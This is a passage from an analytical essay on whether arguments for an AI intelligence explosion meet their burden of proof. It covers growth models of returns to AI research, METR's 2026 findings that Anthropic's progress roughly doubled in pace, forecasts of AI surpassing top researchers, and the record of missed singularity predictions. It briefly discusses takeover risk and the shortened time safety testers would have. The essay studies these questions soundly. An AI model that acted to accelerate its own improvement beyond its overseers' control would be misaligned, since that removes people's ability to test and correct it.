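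He also complained that if critics must prove that processor speeds will never rise again, no observation could count against the singularity. That is a fair objection to requiring critics to rule out the possibility. A critic who says that a rapid takeover is improbable has much less to prove. She has to consider all six advantages, but she can give each a low probability without ruling any out.

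### A hundred people and a 1 percent chance

Another argument appeals to how much is at stake, and even the lowest figure in Nielsen's moderate range, 1.2 percent, is just high enough to support it. McDermott had called it a bad idea to spend much time on the singularity when environmental catastrophe and nuclear war were more important, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had said that society's dependence on the internet was more important too. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more so. If there is even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

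One objection is that anyone could make the same argument about any speculative catastrophe. Someone could claim a 1 percent chance that aliens will invade, that a laboratory will create a black hole or that a buried virus will wipe out humanity, and demand a hundred people for each. A thousand such claims would require 100,000 people.

This objection is weaker than it looks if people take the probabilities seriously. If a thousand grave events each have a 1 percent chance of happening in the next century, about ten of them will happen on average. Few people believe that, so most items on the list must have a probability well below 1 percent. The argument from stakes therefore justifies attention only to speculations whose proponents have first defended a probability of about 1 percent.

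Chalmers adds that people can't judge whether thinking about the singularity would be useful until they have done a good deal of it. The same argument could be made for every speculation on the list. It would take less effort to have one or two people examine each for a few months, and add more people only if the first results justify it.

The argument also supports only modest spending. At $200,000 each, the hundred people would cost $20 million a year, while the spending that Thorstad criticised in his interview with Into AI Safety runs to hundreds of millions of dollars. Spending that much requires a higher probability, or better evidence that the money would reduce the danger. But a critic who thinks that even a hundred people are too many needs reasons to believe that the chance is far below 1 percent, or that their thinking would achieve almost nothing.

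## Whether evidence of AI improving AI meets the burden

Chalmers and Thorstad disagree partly about something measurable. An intelligence explosion requires AI systems that do AI research to speed up later research more than rising difficulty slows it down. Otherwise, progress would slow even if these systems took over every researcher's job.

### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for innovation in general. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* means reaching the same ability with half the computation. Let *R* be research effort. Then

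d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) · *R*^*λ*.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. The exponent *λ* measures how much progress increases with effort. If it is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If it is lower, twice the effort brings less than twice the progress because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If it is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that a given effort produces.

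When AI systems do the research, *R* depends on *A*, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. If *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), which rises with *A* only if *λ* is greater than *β*. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is the returns to research, so growth accelerates only if *r* is above 1. In the long run, *r* is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort.

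The table takes *β* as 1 and assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months:

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 15 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2 years 11 months |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 1 year 8 months |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 1 year |

Any value above 1 also makes the equation reach infinity on a finite date, but the difference between 15 years and 1 year appears long before that date.

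Research effort may rise less than efficiency. If doubling *A* multiplies effort by only 2^*γ*, with *γ* below 1, the condition becomes *r* × *γ* > 1. With an *r* of 1.2, for example, each doubling of efficiency must raise research effort by more than 78 percent.

### Turing's computer and Thorstad's obstacles

Chalmers's proportionality thesis about AI improving AI is that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. He thought a 10 percent gain in ability would, if anything, lead to a gain of well over 10 percent in the next generation. His example was that Turing had a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person, which was enough to produce a computer rather than "nothing of importance".

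Thorstad objects that Chalmers relies on a single observation, and that he took it from a time when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so he was unlikely to see diminishing returns. Chalmers also moves from a claim about intelligence to one about design ability, but some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Nor is it obvious that the difference in design ability was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything. The example therefore contains only one generation of improvement and provides no evidence about *β*.

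Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are the easiest to catch. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. The chip industry kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing its research effort eighteenfold.

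These figures show that *β* is above zero. But growth slows down only if *β* is greater than *λ*, and Thorstad's chip example suggests that it is smaller. Transistor counts that double every two years double about 21.5 times in those 43 years, while an eighteenfold increase in research effort is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing the first number by the second gives an *r* of about 5. If research effort had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, progress in chips would have accelerated sharply even though ideas were getting harder to find. That assumption is doubtful, because a chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much chip research.

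Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If engineers can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time without limit, but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad adds that chipmakers now work with parts only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser circuits need more power and overheat, and that a new factory costs billions of dollars. These last three limits apply mainly to hardware. A loop that improved only software could run on existing chips, but any step that couldn't be sped up would still limit it.

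His last objection is that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance. He cites a survey that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In chess, however, the pattern depends on how performance is measured. Each 400-point gain in Elo rating multiplies a player's odds of winning against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

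Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by following the whole loop, from software efficiency to ability and from ability to research effort. Changing the scale used to measure ability changes the strength of each link but not their product. Thorstad's objection then becomes a question of how much extra research people get from a more efficient system. He also concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge.

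### The two halves of "Rebooting the Singularity"

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use that concession in the philosophical half of *Rebooting the Singularity*. They take the singularity hypothesis to predict a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The weak version does not require this period to last until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people, so most of what Thorstad says about the long run does not apply to it. Such a period could still be dangerous, because if a company makes three years of progress in one, its safety testers have a third of the time to find out what each new system can do.

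This half of the paper doesn't show that the rapid period will come. In the empirical half, the two authors also defend strong growth, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model like the one above. They set *γ* to 1 by default, so the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to available computation.

When Kirk-Giannini shared a draft online, one reader objected to this assumption. The reader wrote that a second researcher brings new ideas and training, while a second copy of an AI system is an identical clone, and a company staffed by clones would have the same blind spots throughout. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of a talented engineer called Ava. If she were copied, he argued, her copies could retrain and think of new things, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates.

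They may both be right, but about different numbers of copies. A second Ava is probably worth more than the next person on the hiring list, but the millionth may add very little. *γ* has to stay near 1 only for a while to produce a brief acceleration, but it has to stay high as the copies multiply for the strong version to hold.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. The research group Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, starting with computer chess because it is one of the few fields with frequent measurements of progress.

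Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assess such estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. In all three fields, a substantial part of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and extend below 1. The data are also poor, because counts of published papers miss ideas from other fields, and counts of a company's own staff and computers leave out research done elsewhere.

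Epoch AI warns that progress borrowed from other fields makes the case for an explosion look too strong. Suppose the number of chess programmers doubles and their programs become four times as efficient. Efficiency has doubled twice for one doubling of programmers, so *r* is 2. If one of those two doublings came from a technique others invented for language translation, the chess programmers' own work produced only one doubling, and *r* is 1.

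Small differences in *r* greatly change how long the doublings take. The *Rebooting* draft gave an *r* of 1.51 for linear programming, a method for finding the best way to use limited resources, but the reader who compared AI copies to clones noticed that Epoch's table seemed to give a middle estimate of 1.08. Kirk-Giannini acknowledged errors in the figures. Under the assumptions of the table above, ten doublings take about 20 months if *r* is 1.51 and 47 months if it is 1.08.

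An estimate of *r* also depends on how much of the progress researchers attribute to labour and how much to computing power. Suppose a company's software becomes 3.5 times as efficient each year, while its research labour grows 1.6-fold and its computing power fourfold. If only labour matters, the returns to labour are 2.7. If labour and computing power matter equally, the returns to labour alone are 0.7. The same growth rates therefore imply an explosion on a fixed stock of chips under the first assumption and rule it out under the second.

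### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* asks whether, with that fixed stock of chips, progress could keep accelerating through better software alone after AI systems had taken over AI research. The difficulty is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If there are a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of them may spend their time waiting to run tests.

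How much AI researchers could achieve depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important. If they are perfect substitutes, a thousandfold increase in labour alone raises research effort about 500-fold. In a common middle case, where effort rises with the square root of labour, it rises 32-fold. If they are fairly strong complements, effort can't double, however many AI researchers the company adds. Research effort then stops rising, so an *r* above 1 doesn't help.

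Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on AI companies to test whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. In their basic specification, the two were substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of the experiments that a leading company has to run, the two were complements. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's team, which described these findings as inconclusive in its paper. The study therefore does not establish whether limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion.

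Forethought replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If a test that used to need a thousand chips needs only a hundred, a company with a fixed stock can run ten times as many. This works only if small tests are good enough, and they may not be. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study which found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Some of the best ideas may be of little use until a company has more chips. Their paper also offers the more hopeful explanation that researchers looked for ideas that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of ideas.

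### How strong the whole loop is

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation for the loop as a whole. Software efficiency had been tripling each year while research inputs also tripled, so they set *r* to 1. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Doubling the computation used in training adds about 4.5 points, and they assumed doubling software efficiency adds the same. For progress to accelerate without growth in outside inputs, each point then has to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

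By one estimate, each one-point increase in a model's score raised staff productivity by about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, made by the AI company Anthropic, scored 16 points higher than the company's February 2025 model. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which matches 16 successive gains of 9 percent. By this estimate, doubling software efficiency raised research effort by a little under 50 percent, short of the 100 percent required.

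This counts against the claim that a self-sustaining explosion had already begun. The researchers think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a lower figure would make the loop weaker still. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they expect the figure to be rising, since each new model has been more useful for research than the last. In July 2026 two of them wrote a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which they called the calculation a very loose first draft and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is not evidence that such an acceleration is coming, but it should discourage critics from treating 9 percent as permanent.

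### Measurements inside a laboratory

Most early evidence from inside AI companies came from asking staff how much AI helped them. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain. Such answers are hard to trust. An earlier trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey was of little use for judging the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

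Code output is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that each researcher's effective output had at least doubled, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The new code may well not meet that condition, because AI systems can write long-winded code very quickly.

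METR then obtained much better access. From August to October 2026, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main results, which compare the period since October 2025 with the nineteen months before it:

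| Measurement | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

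This is the best evidence so far for the weak version. A prediction that AI would at least double the pace of AI research within five years could have failed badly, and one company has come close to fulfilling it. But the lowest estimate, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration. The drop to 1.4 may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. It may also mean that Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

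The interpretation also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models can still see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the usual pace before and after. Including unreleased models makes that interpretation much harder to defend.

The public also can't examine most of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping Anthropic's competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic, so its judgment deserves more weight than the company's own. But proponents who rely on the hidden evidence are asking critics to trust a report of it, and they have not met the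 burden of production in public.

Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for concern at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in a financial filing that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already had. She works at METR but had not seen the hidden evidence. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds that the company's July models may already have crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

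### Faster progress and accelerating progress

A company can double its pace of progress without starting an explosion. Suppose *λ* and *β* are both 1, and research effort and software efficiency each triple every year. New AI tools then double research effort once and bring no further gains. Progress immediately doubles in speed, but researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so the pace falls to 1.4 times the old rate after six months and 1.2 times after a year. Eventually, software improves at the old rate again, but stays about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been.

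A pace that stays doubled for a year is better evidence than a brief spurt, because AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain it. Cotra estimated how large that contribution must now be. AI's ability depends on both software and training computation. If each normally provides half of the progress, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, and if software provides two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in discovering better software, research labour then has to become roughly six to nine times as productive. Cotra started her range at four times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up, then raised the estimate to about ten because the easy ideas had been running out faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

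The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra calls her figure very uncertain and staff surveys have the faults that METR found in May. But her reasoning does show that doubling the pace of a whole laboratory is much harder than doubling its programmers' productivity.

The evidence does not show that the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only if progress would speed up without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power, and Anthropic's inputs were still growing. METR concluded that faster growth in training computation does not explain the extra speed, but continued growth in computation may still be necessary to keep the loop going. Forethought's scenario of an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips therefore remains untested.

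The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, nevertheless changed its forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Crediting AI with 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4 percent, even in their most aggressive model.

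They then estimated when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gains in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
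| Extending the rise in research gains per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

All the authors now expect such systems in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

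The five methods draw heavily on data from one company, so they are not independent evidence. If Anthropic's index exaggerates its progress, several of the dates move together. The last method has a further weakness. It discards every run that failed to match the observed speed-up, which leaves the model's most aggressive settings. That is reasonable if those settings are correct, but the unexpected speed-up may instead mean that the model is wrong, and its authors could not decide why it had failed. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

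These forecasts support more than the weak version, since AI systems that outperform the best human researchers would meet Chalmers's definition of AI+, at least in research. They fall short of the strong version, which requires improvement to continue well past that level. Nobody has measured *r* or seen which bottlenecks appear there.

Faster progress in AI research may also not carry over to other fields. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which are the easiest for AI systems to practise because a computer can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities that help to improve algorithms from "broad" ones that matter to the economy, and they think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. Such an acceleration could end quickly. For example, if a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, no researcher, human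 or machine, can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. The acceleration could also continue for years in mathematics and programming while abilities that are harder to test improved slowly. Good's argument would then be partly right, but AI would not have transformed the world as Vinge expected.

Companies could narrow these uncertainties fairly cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to see how far one can replace the other. This would be expensive with human staff, so a company could instead vary the amount of AI labour, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to publish how much they spend on running AI researchers, on which they found no public data.

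## Whether the idea's long history entitles it to a hearing

Some critics see no need to look at evidence such as METR's. People have been talking about the singularity since 1951, and these critics think it would have arrived by now if it were ever going to. Some proponents argue that an idea that has lasted so long must have some merit.

### What age proves

The idea predates 1951. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. He based it on how fast coal output was doubling and later extended it to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

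Age alone does not separate good ideas from bad ones. Greek philosophers proposed in the fifth century BC that matter consists of atoms, and the last serious doubters among physicists accepted this in about 1910. Astrology is at least as old and still has millions of believers, but astrologers do no better than chance when researchers test them.

An idea can last simply because people like it. Suppose that 80 percent of true ideas and 60 percent of appealing false ones are still in circulation after 75 years. Survival then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, which raises a prior of 10 percent to 13 percent. If well-informed critics attack the ideas throughout that time, fewer of the false ones should last. If 80 percent of true ideas and 10 percent of false ones survive, the ratio is 8, and the same prior rises to 47 percent.

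For most of its history, the idea of a singularity had few critics of this kind. The one known review of Turing's 1951 broadcast ignored his forecast, and nobody organised a discussion of Vinge's version until 1998. Critics then led proponents to narrow their claims. Vinge stopped defending the claim that nothing after the singularity can be predicted, and Chalmers defends an intelligence explosion that may take centuries and need not reach infinity. Proponents can therefore claim only that these narrower versions have survived criticism.

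It is sometimes fair to stop considering an old idea. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. It had already examined many, and it had general reasons from mechanics to expect the next one to fail too.

The academicians were less successful with stones that fall from the sky, which people had also been reporting since ancient times. In 1772 three of them, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, concluded that a stone villagers had seen fall four years earlier was an ordinary rock struck by lightning. In 1803 thousands of stones fell near the town of L'Aigle, and the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot gathered enough evidence there to show that the villagers had probably been right.

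The academicians had a well-tested principle against perpetual motion, but they rejected reports of stones falling from the sky on little more than a sense that the story was absurd. Critics of the singularity have no principle that strong. Physics limits computers, but the limits are very high, and the evidence on diminishing returns is mixed. So critics can't yet refuse to examine the next argument for an intelligence explosion, as the Academy refused to examine perpetual motion machines.

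### How the dated forecasts have fared

Critics who bring up the idea's age usually mean that its predicted dates have passed. For the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources and found that Good had changed his date several times. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, that is, between 1972 and 1989.

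In 1962, Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for slightly more. They could educate it and ask it to design a better machine. He gave 1978 as the date for this. In his 1965 paper, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years.

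Vinge knew in 1993 that such predictions had become a joke. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the last thirty years. Vinge therefore gave calendar dates, so that nobody could accuse him of moving the deadline. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), his notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge kept the same dates and called the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. He died in 2024, six years before the end of the period he had predicted.

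Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about computers that double their own speed also included a date. In a passage quoted by the blogger Papworth, Yudkowsky compared the growth of computing speed with an estimate of the brain's processing power and found that "the numbers match in: 2021". If machines had taken over the research that year, his series would have reached infinity in 2025, the same year as Adams's.

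| Forecast | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adams: progress becomes "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 | 1909 | Failed |
| Good: an explosion in 1978 | 1962 | Failed |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2000 | 1965 | Did not happen |
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | 1993 | Nobody had created it by 2023, though some may say the means existed |
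| Vinge: surprise if it comes before 2005 or after 2030 | 1993 | Open, with about four years left |
| Yudkowsky: computers match the brain's power in 2021 | 1996 | Roughly right about the hardware, but machines did not take over AI research |
| Kurzweil: machines match human intelligence in 2029 | 1999 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity in 2045 | 2005 | Open |

Proponents had a poor forecasting record in the twentieth century, and von Foerster's prediction of a doomsday for the human population has just failed too. The forecasts whose dates have not yet passed look more plausible than they did ten years ago. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI systems will outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, Vinge's forecast will have come true three years before its 2030 deadline.

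Sceptics and cautious forecasters also gave dates and figures. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent correctly said in more than 50 years.

Later sceptics did worse. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, speculated in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in 1997. Fisher and Severini describe a 2005 forecast by Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil. Modis argues that growth under competition follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. He fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72 percent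 of people, though he warned that this figure was only notional. In the United States, internet use is now above 90 percent.

The best test of recent caution comes from a forecasting tournament held between June and October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. One question was whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school mathematicians, by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 percent and the experts at 8.6 percent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score.

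| Forecast | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 percent of surveyed computer scientists: adult human intelligence is more than 50 years away | 1972 | Right |
| Hofstadter: no program that can only play chess will beat everyone | 1979 | Failed in 1997 |
| Modis: internet use levels off at about 72 percent | 2005 | Failed |
| Chalmers: surprise if human-level AI comes within thirty years | 2010 | Open until 2040 |
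| Tournament: a 2.3 or 8.6 percent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | It happened |

The superforecasters scored 0.95 on the Olympiad question and the experts 0.84, measured by squared error, where lower is better and a forecast of 50 percent always gets 0.25. One bad score proves little, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 43 different events a 2.3 percent chance each should expect one of them to happen. But *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's own commentary, reports that language models also did much better than expected on three standard tests. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress most, but they were about as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so they seem to have had trouble with AI in particular.

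The complaint that AI forecasts are always too optimistic fits the 1960s well, but not 2022. Someone who expected slow progress because Good's generation had been too optimistic would have underestimated it.

Neither these tables nor any other list of famous forecasts is a fair sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the individual predictions in one well-known collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one writer's series of interviews. Most early AI papers gave no date. He suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, which would leave enthusiasts overrepresented in the record.

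### What a missed date refutes

A missed date should lower the probability of the event, but often by less than critics suppose. Someone in 1965 might have given an ultraintelligent machine a 55 percent chance of arriving before 2000, a 25 percent chance of arriving between 2000 and 2050, and a 20 percent chance of arriving later or never. When 2000 passed without one, she would have had to rule out the first possibility and scale up the other two in proportion. Her probability of a machine by 2050 would have fallen from 80 percent to 25/45, or 56 percent, but her probability of one arriving between 2000 and 2050 would have risen from 25 percent to the same 56 percent.

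This assumes that her original figures were sensible and that the miss was bad luck. If she got them all from one method, the miss is also evidence against that method, and she should trust the 25 percent figure less too.

A missed date refutes whatever the forecaster derived it from. Adams got 2025 directly from his law of acceleration, so the law is wrong. Good got 1978 by guessing that a lizard's intelligence was most of the way to Newton's. Either that guess or his estimate of how soon engineers would build a machine as intelligent as a lizard was wrong. But Good's argument for an intelligence explosion applies only once an ultraintelligent machine exists. Nobody had built one by 1978 or 2000, so those years did not test the argument.

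A prediction can miss its date and still come true later. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. His date was wrong, but it would also have been wrong to conclude in 1967 that computers would never beat the champion, since one did thirty years later.

A proponent can abuse this defence by moving the date each time it passes. If no missed date ever counts against the claim, then whether it is true makes no difference to what anyone should expect to see. Vinge avoided this by describing in advance what failure would look like. If the singularity was not going to happen, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate increasingly complex design work. The result might look like a golden age, but progress would end. Processor clock speeds did level off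 in about 2005, but engineers kept making chips with more transistors and linking more chips together, so the general slowdown he described did not come.

### Grounds for refusing to argue

Nobody has time to examine every claim, so people often judge a claim by where it comes from. This can be sensible, since someone who gets an unsigned email about a miracle cure for baldness doesn't need to read the chemistry. But a person commits the genetic fallacy if he treats a claim's origin as proof that it is false. The origin is evidence against the claim only to the extent that true claims come from such sources less often than false ones do, and it counts for little once somebody has examined the claim itself.

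The science writer Erik Sofge used several of these shortcuts in *The End Is A.I.*, an article in Popular Science. He called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven before the world ends. He also objected that a science fiction writer had proposed it and that AI researchers had missed their deadlines.

Vinge often heard the singularity compared to the Rapture. In his 2010 notes, he replied that one of his routes to the singularity was a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. If that resembled a religion, he wrote, it would be animism, the belief that spirits live in ordinary objects. He thought there were religious analogies "in all directions" because technology had begun to touch on the deepest questions about the mind. This is a good answer, because if every large claim about minds resembles some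 religion, a claim will have that resemblance whether or not it is true.

A better version of the objection compares the singularity with earlier secular hopes of deliverance. The novelist David Brin made this comparison in a 1998 comment on Vinge's idea, recalling that bright people had put their faith in Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power too cheap to meter, and colonies in space. Someone who knows only that the singularity is supposed to end poverty and death can reasonably put it in this class and give that promise a low prior probability. Brin still thought a singularity highly likely.

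That shortcut applies to the promise of deliverance, not to forecasts of what machines will be able to do. Nuclear reactors worked, for example, even though their power never became too cheap to meter. The shortcut is also fair against parts of Kurzweil's account. Fisher and Severini note that he called the singularity humanity's "destiny" and described the spread of order as the purpose of technological change. A critic who has seen no evidence for a purpose in the universe can set those passages aside. The charge that belief in the singularity rests on faith is separate, because it concerns the believers' reasons and not what their belief resembles.

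Some proponents expect people to live for ever as software. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot examined their motives using "terror management" theory, which holds that people take comfort in certain beliefs because they fear death. The hope of uploading one's mind to a computer could meet the same need as the hope of heaven. Proudfoot accepted that this does not show the prediction to be false, any more than it refutes a religion.

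A motive matters when we have to take someone's word. If an investor in an AI company says superintelligence is two years away and gives no reasons, we should discount his opinion, because he would gain from our believing it. If he publishes measurements, we can check those instead. Wishful thinking also poorly explains why many people expect the singularity and dread it. Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result of the singularity and wrote that he would be more comfortable if it were a thousand years away.

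Sofge's point about science fiction is partly wrong historically. Good described an intelligence explosion before Vinge published any fiction about superhuman machines. Chalmers noticed that very few of the stories usually mentioned in discussions of the idea contain such an explosion. He thought the closest was John W. Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution", in which people under attack by aliens build machines that design ever more intelligent machines until they can win the war. That story came before Good's account, but nobody has shown that he took the idea from it.

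Novelists have imagined both moon landings and time machines, so an idea's appearance in fiction is little evidence for or against it. Sofge made the better point that fiction writers can skip explaining how a machine becomes self-aware. In Vinge's novella *True Names*, an abandoned government program gradually becomes self-aware offstage, and in *The Terminator* the military computer "got smart". A reader who finds the same gap in a forecast may fairly set the forecast aside until someone fills it. Vinge's NASA paper has this gap, since it suggests that large computer networks may "wake up" but does not explain how, though Good's argument does not depend on machines waking up.

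Critics can also make the reverse mistake of arguing against fiction. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, complains that they often attack the plot of *The Terminator*, in which malevolent robots hunt people down, although most researchers who worry about superintelligence reject that plot. These researchers fear a machine that is indifferent to people, as road builders are to an anthill in their path.

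Missed dates are a fair reason to ignore the next date from someone who uses the same method, but not to ignore the argument. Critics should also report past predictions accurately. Sofge cited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying in 1970 that machines would match human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser traced the quotation to a *Life* magazine article that also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky vehemently denied saying it. Sofge also quoted Simon's prediction that machines would soon be able to do any work a man can do. In context, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some kinds of manual work and in services that need face-to-face contact.

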